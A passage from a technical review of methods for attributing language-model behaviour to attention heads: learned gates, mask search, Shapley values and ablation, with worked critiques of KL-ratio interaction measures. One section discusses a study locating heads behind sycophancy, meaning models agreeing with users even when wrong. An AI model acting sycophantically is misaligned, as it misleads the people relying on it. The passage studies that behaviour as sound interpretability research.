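Nam and colleagues applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, and a version of Llama-3.2-3B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were maths problems with worked solutions, questions about syntax, and common-sense questions. They repeated every fit with ten random seeds. They counted a head as irrelevant or facilitating if its score for that category was at least 0.5. On the syntax and common-sense tasks, about 64% of heads were irrelevant and about 26% were facilitating. On maths, 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating.

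To check the labels, they started from the $G^+$ gates and switched off heads in order of each score. The log-probability of the correct text fell as they removed facilitating heads, hardly changed as they removed irrelevant ones, and rose as they removed interfering ones until none were left. This supports the labels in the setting that produced them. But the $G^+$ gates had already shut off most of the interfering heads, so the check doesn't show what removing the same heads from the intact model would do.

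They also compared the scores with causal mediation analysis in the 3-billion-parameter instruction model, where they swapped single heads' outputs between matched prompts. The heads that mattered in those tests had higher facilitation scores than the others, both on six word tasks such as giving antonyms (p < 10⁻⁸) and on abstract patterns such as ABA (p < 10⁻¹⁵). The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head that seemed irrelevant in one fit was often facilitating in another.

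### Several sets that are each enough

The next table gives the share of heads that had a role in all ten runs and the share that had a role in at least one. Each range covers the four models.

| Task | Facilitating, every run | Facilitating, at least one | Interfering, every run | Interfering, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
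| Maths | 18–38% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

If the same heads did the syntax task in every run, the first two figures in the top row would both be about 26%. If each run picked its 26% at random, 95% of heads would be facilitating in at least one run and almost none in every run. The actual figures are closer to the random case. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads that can each do the task, with little overlap between them.

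This can happen when two heads are redundant. If either one can supply the whole output, the nudge to shut can close one gate without losing that output, but not both. One head is then labeled facilitating and the other irrelevant, and a different seed may swap the labels.

Many heads also help in some training runs and harm in others. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating on the syntax task in at least one run and 57.2% were interfering in at least one, so at least 29% of all heads changed label between runs. Nam and colleagues take this as evidence that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. That is probably right for many of these heads, but a head with almost no effect could also change label because of small differences between training runs. There is stronger evidence that several sets of heads are each sufficient for a task, because a set that does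 the task is sufficient regardless of how training found it.

The gates can also separate two ways of doing the same task. Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates to preserve performance when the prompt gives instructions and destroy it when the prompt gives ten examples, and another set to do the reverse. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals and the gates preserved learning from examples, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. When the gates instead preserved following instructions, accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, to 21%, so the two abilities evidently share some heads, at least for this task.

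### Searching for the strongest set

Yan and colleagues use a similar soft mask for a different question: which set of a given size changes the output most? In their gender-bias experiments, a mask value $m_h$ of 0 keeps a head's normal attention weights, 1 swaps in the weights from the prompt with the other pronoun, and values between mix the two. If $\ell(m)$ is the resulting relative change in the bias ratio, they minimise

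$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)}+\lambda_1\sum_h m_h+\lambda_2\sum_h m_h(1-m_h).$$

The first term falls as the effect grows. Using its reciprocal form keeps a few huge ratios from dominating training. The second term penalises large sets of heads, and the third penalises intermediate mask values, since $m(1-m)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. The researchers raise both penalties gradually, and stop when the number of heads with a mask above 0.5 has fallen to the target.

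On GPT-2 medium and Winogender, another set of pronoun sentences, the search took 1.56 minutes, compared with 2.76 for top-k selection and 357 for greedy selection. With 40% of the heads, the set it found had an effect of 0.233, close to greedy selection's 0.237 and well above top-k's 0.205. Its speed advantage over top-k grows with model size because top-k needs a separate run for every head. It was slower than top-k on GPT-2 small but more than eight times as fast on GPT-2 XL.

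These times exclude tuning the penalties, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge the method needs. Gradient descent may also settle on a poor set. With 10% of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B on Winogender, the search found a set with an effect of 0.366, while simply taking the top heads gave 0.450. The search returns a set of heads, so we can't tell from it how much each head contributes or whether another set would do as well.

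### Averaging over every order of removal

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among the heads that produce it. Imagine removing all $n$ heads one after another and recording how much the output falls at each step. A head's Shapley value is its average fall over all $n!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_h=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[V(A\cup\{h\})-V(A)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the set of heads still present just after $h$ goes, and $V(A)$ is the output with only those heads in place.

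For the two fully redundant heads with an output capped at 2, removing either head alone has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 2.

| Order of removal | Fall when *a* goes | Fall when *b* goes |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 0 | 2 |
| *b*, then *a* | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each head gets a Shapley value of 1. Shapley values always sum to the joint effect, however strongly the heads interact. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses this property to divide a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs, which determine where the head attends and what it copies. Three inputs have only eight combinations, so the values can be computed exactly.

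For two heads, the Shapley value equals the single-head effect plus half the interaction, here 0 + 2/2 = 1. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) extends this to larger groups by adding half of the head's interaction with each other head, though it computes these terms from how varied the heads' attention is, not from removals. This shortcut ignores interactions among three or more heads, so it gives 0 to each head in the earlier example of three heads that can each reach the cap alone. The true Shapley value is 2/3, because each head is removed last in a third of the orders.

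A Shapley value also doesn't show how heads interact. Suppose two heads together produce an output of 2. If both are needed, removing either one first eliminates the whole output, so each head gets a value of 1 when averaged over the two orders. Each also gets 1 if either head alone can produce the full output, or if each independently adds 1. But removing just one head lowers the output by 2 in the first case, 0 in the second and 1 in the third.

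Held and Yang (*Shapley Head Pruning*, 2022) used Shapley values to find heads that hurt the multilingual model XLM-R in particular languages. They defined $V$ as accuracy on 512 examples. An exact calculation for 144 heads would need $2^{144}$ evaluations, so they removed heads in randomly sampled orders and stopped sampling a head once it was unlikely to be harmful. They also stopped each order when half the heads were gone, to focus on the model when it was close to its normal state.

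Stopping early changes what the score measures. When a head is removed in the first half of an order, any particular other head has already been removed only about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time over complete orders. If we average only over the removals made before stopping, our two redundant heads would score about 0.5 each instead of 1, and the scores would no longer have to sum to the joint effect.

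For pruning, this probably did little harm. Removing the heads with negative values significantly improved accuracy in 12 of 15 languages on a task like MultiNLI, and significantly reduced it in none. The largest gain was in labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so part of the gain didn't depend on which heads were removed. Removing heads chosen by Michel and colleagues' gradient score, which ignores whether a head helps or harms, lowered accuracy to 48.9%.

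Held and Yang found the same set of negative heads in three separate runs. A Shapley value averages over many combinations of heads, so it should change less from run to run than the roles that the gates assign. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the result describes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head effect | The loss when one head goes and all others stay | One run per head and prompt |
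| Gates of Nam and colleagues | The head's role in one set of heads that does the task | Three short training runs per seed, with several seeds |
| Search of Yan and colleagues | A set of a given size with a large joint effect | One short training run, plus tuning |
| Shapley value | The head's average effect over all orders of removal | $2^n$ combinations of $n$ heads, or many sampled orders |

### Pairs of heads in a study of sycophancy

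None of these scores measures the interaction between two particular heads. Measuring it requires removing the heads separately and together. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) does this in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The study used Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-following model from Google. Across 948 situations with social pressure to agree, the model played people who give in out of warmth, for social advantage, or to avoid conflict.

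The sycophancy study set heads' outputs to zero and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and altered models. It then divided the KL from removing two heads together by the sum of the KLs from removing each one alone, and called the pair "synergistic" if this ratio was above 1 and "redundant" if it was below. The table shows the results for the warm persona. The last column, calculated for this report, shows which ratios are possible if the two heads' effects on the logits simply add.

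| Pair | Joint KL | Sum of single KLs | Ratio | Label | Possible if effects add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic | 0.00–2.00 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | Synergistic | 0.19–1.81 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | Synergistic | 0.16–1.84 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant | 0.07–1.93 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant | 0.02–1.98 |
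| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant | 0.01–1.99 |

All six ratios fall inside the possible range, so none of them is evidence of an interaction.

### Why additive effects can give a ratio of 2

The reason is that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If removing a head changes the logits by $v$, then

$$D(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(v),$$

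where Var is the same probability-weighted variance as in Gong and colleagues' growth score. Doubling every change in the logits therefore quadruples the divergence.

Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and removing either of two heads raises the logit difference between them by 0.2. Each removal alone gives a KL of 0.0050. If the effects add exactly, removing both heads raises the difference by 0.4, which gives a KL of 0.0199. The single KLs sum to 0.0100, so the ratio of the joint KL to that sum is 1.99. If removing the second head instead lowered the difference by 0.2, removing both would change nothing, and the ratio would be 0.

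In general, if the logit changes $v_a$ and $v_b$ add, then

$$\text{ratio}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v_a+v_b)}{\operatorname{Var}(v_a)+\operatorname{Var}(v_b)}=1+\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(v_a,v_b)}{\operatorname{Var}(v_a)+\operatorname{Var}(v_b)}.$$

The ratio is 1 only if the two changes are uncorrelated. It approaches 2 for equal changes in the same direction and 0 for equal changes in opposite directions. The divergences in the study are small enough for the approximation to work well. Li and Janson's loss gap has the same problem.

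The three "synergistic" pairs may therefore just be heads that push the predictions in similar directions. The word "redundant" fits the other pairs even less well. Jain and colleagues describe them as backups that can substitute for each other, but removing two such heads should then do more damage than the single effects suggest, as with the name movers and their backups, and here it did less. For heads 22.10 and 22.11, the larger single KL must be at least half of 0.019, so removing both heads changed the predictions less than half as much as removing one of them. Heads that push in opposite directions would produce this pattern.

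Jain and colleagues also removed larger groups.

| Persona | Ratio for 6 heads | Ratio for 10 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Seeking advantage | 0.17 | 1.48 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.24 | 1.27 |

They call the 0.96 approximately additive, but a ratio near 1 is compatible both with exact addition and with a joint effect on the logits that is only a third of the sum. If the effects of ten heads add exactly, the ratio can lie anywhere between 0 and 10. It would be 10 if all ten changed the logits equally and in the same direction, and 1 if their changes were uncorrelated. The ratio could also be 1 if the heads' effects overlapped heavily. Suppose all ten pushed equally in the same direction, but removing them together changed the logits only 3.2 times as much as removing one. The joint KL would then be about 3.2² = 10 times a single KL, which is the sum of the ten single KLs.

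The simplest remedy is to record the logits, subtract the two single changes from the joint change for each token, and then measure the size of the remainder. Gong and colleagues' work on the name movers uses this difference. With KL alone, and provided the changes are small, a ratio clearly above 2 for a pair would be good evidence of an interaction.

The study also compares two replacement values by dividing the KL after zero replacement by the KL after mean replacement. For head 22.10 and the warm persona, the ratio is 10.8. Mean replacement did less than a tenth of the damage, so most of the damage from zero replacement came from removing the constant part of the head's output. This suggests that the average can stand in for the head's output, although Jain and colleagues take a high ratio to mean that it can't.

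### Heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* reports another case in which the replacement value changed the results. It studies reasoning models, which are further trained to work through problems at length before answering, and looks for heads that became active during this training. The prompts vary so much in length and content that a head's "average output" is hard to define.

In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the team replaced the outputs of five of the new reasoning heads with their means, and separately did the same for five heads that were active only in the model before this training. Both removals lowered the score on AMC, a school maths competition, from about 60 to about 50. Because mean replacement barely separated the two groups, the team set outputs to zero in the main experiments, as a deliberately harsh test of whether the model needs these heads.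 They treat a large drop as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, not as a faithful measure of what the heads normally do.

This is a reasonable limit on the claim, but if we choose a replacement because it separates the groups better, we may be measuring damage from strange inputs. Zeroing heads didn't single out the reasoning heads either. The table shows scores after zeroing 5 to 10 heads from each group in two DeepSeek models.

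| Heads removed | AIME 2024, 1.5B | AMC, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | AMC, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads from the earlier model | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads used for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME, a harder competition, has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem. In the smaller model, removing the trivia heads destroyed performance on both tests, probably because the model can't function normally with those outputs set to zero, rather than because those heads are the most necessary for maths. In the larger model, removing any of the three groups raised the AIME score.

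The team also tried halving heads' outputs. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without long reasoning, and they altered heads that were active only when it answered without it. Removing these heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6, but halving their output lowered it to 20.0. If the effect were proportional to the reduction in output, halving would have given about 33. These differences amount to only two or three problems and could be chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a half-open gate has half the effect of a closed one.

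The apparent benefit of removing the heads also depended on how many attempts the model got. The model was more likely to find a right answer without these heads when it had one or two attempts per AIME problem, but the intact model did better with more attempts, perhaps because the extra heads make it produce a wider range of solutions.
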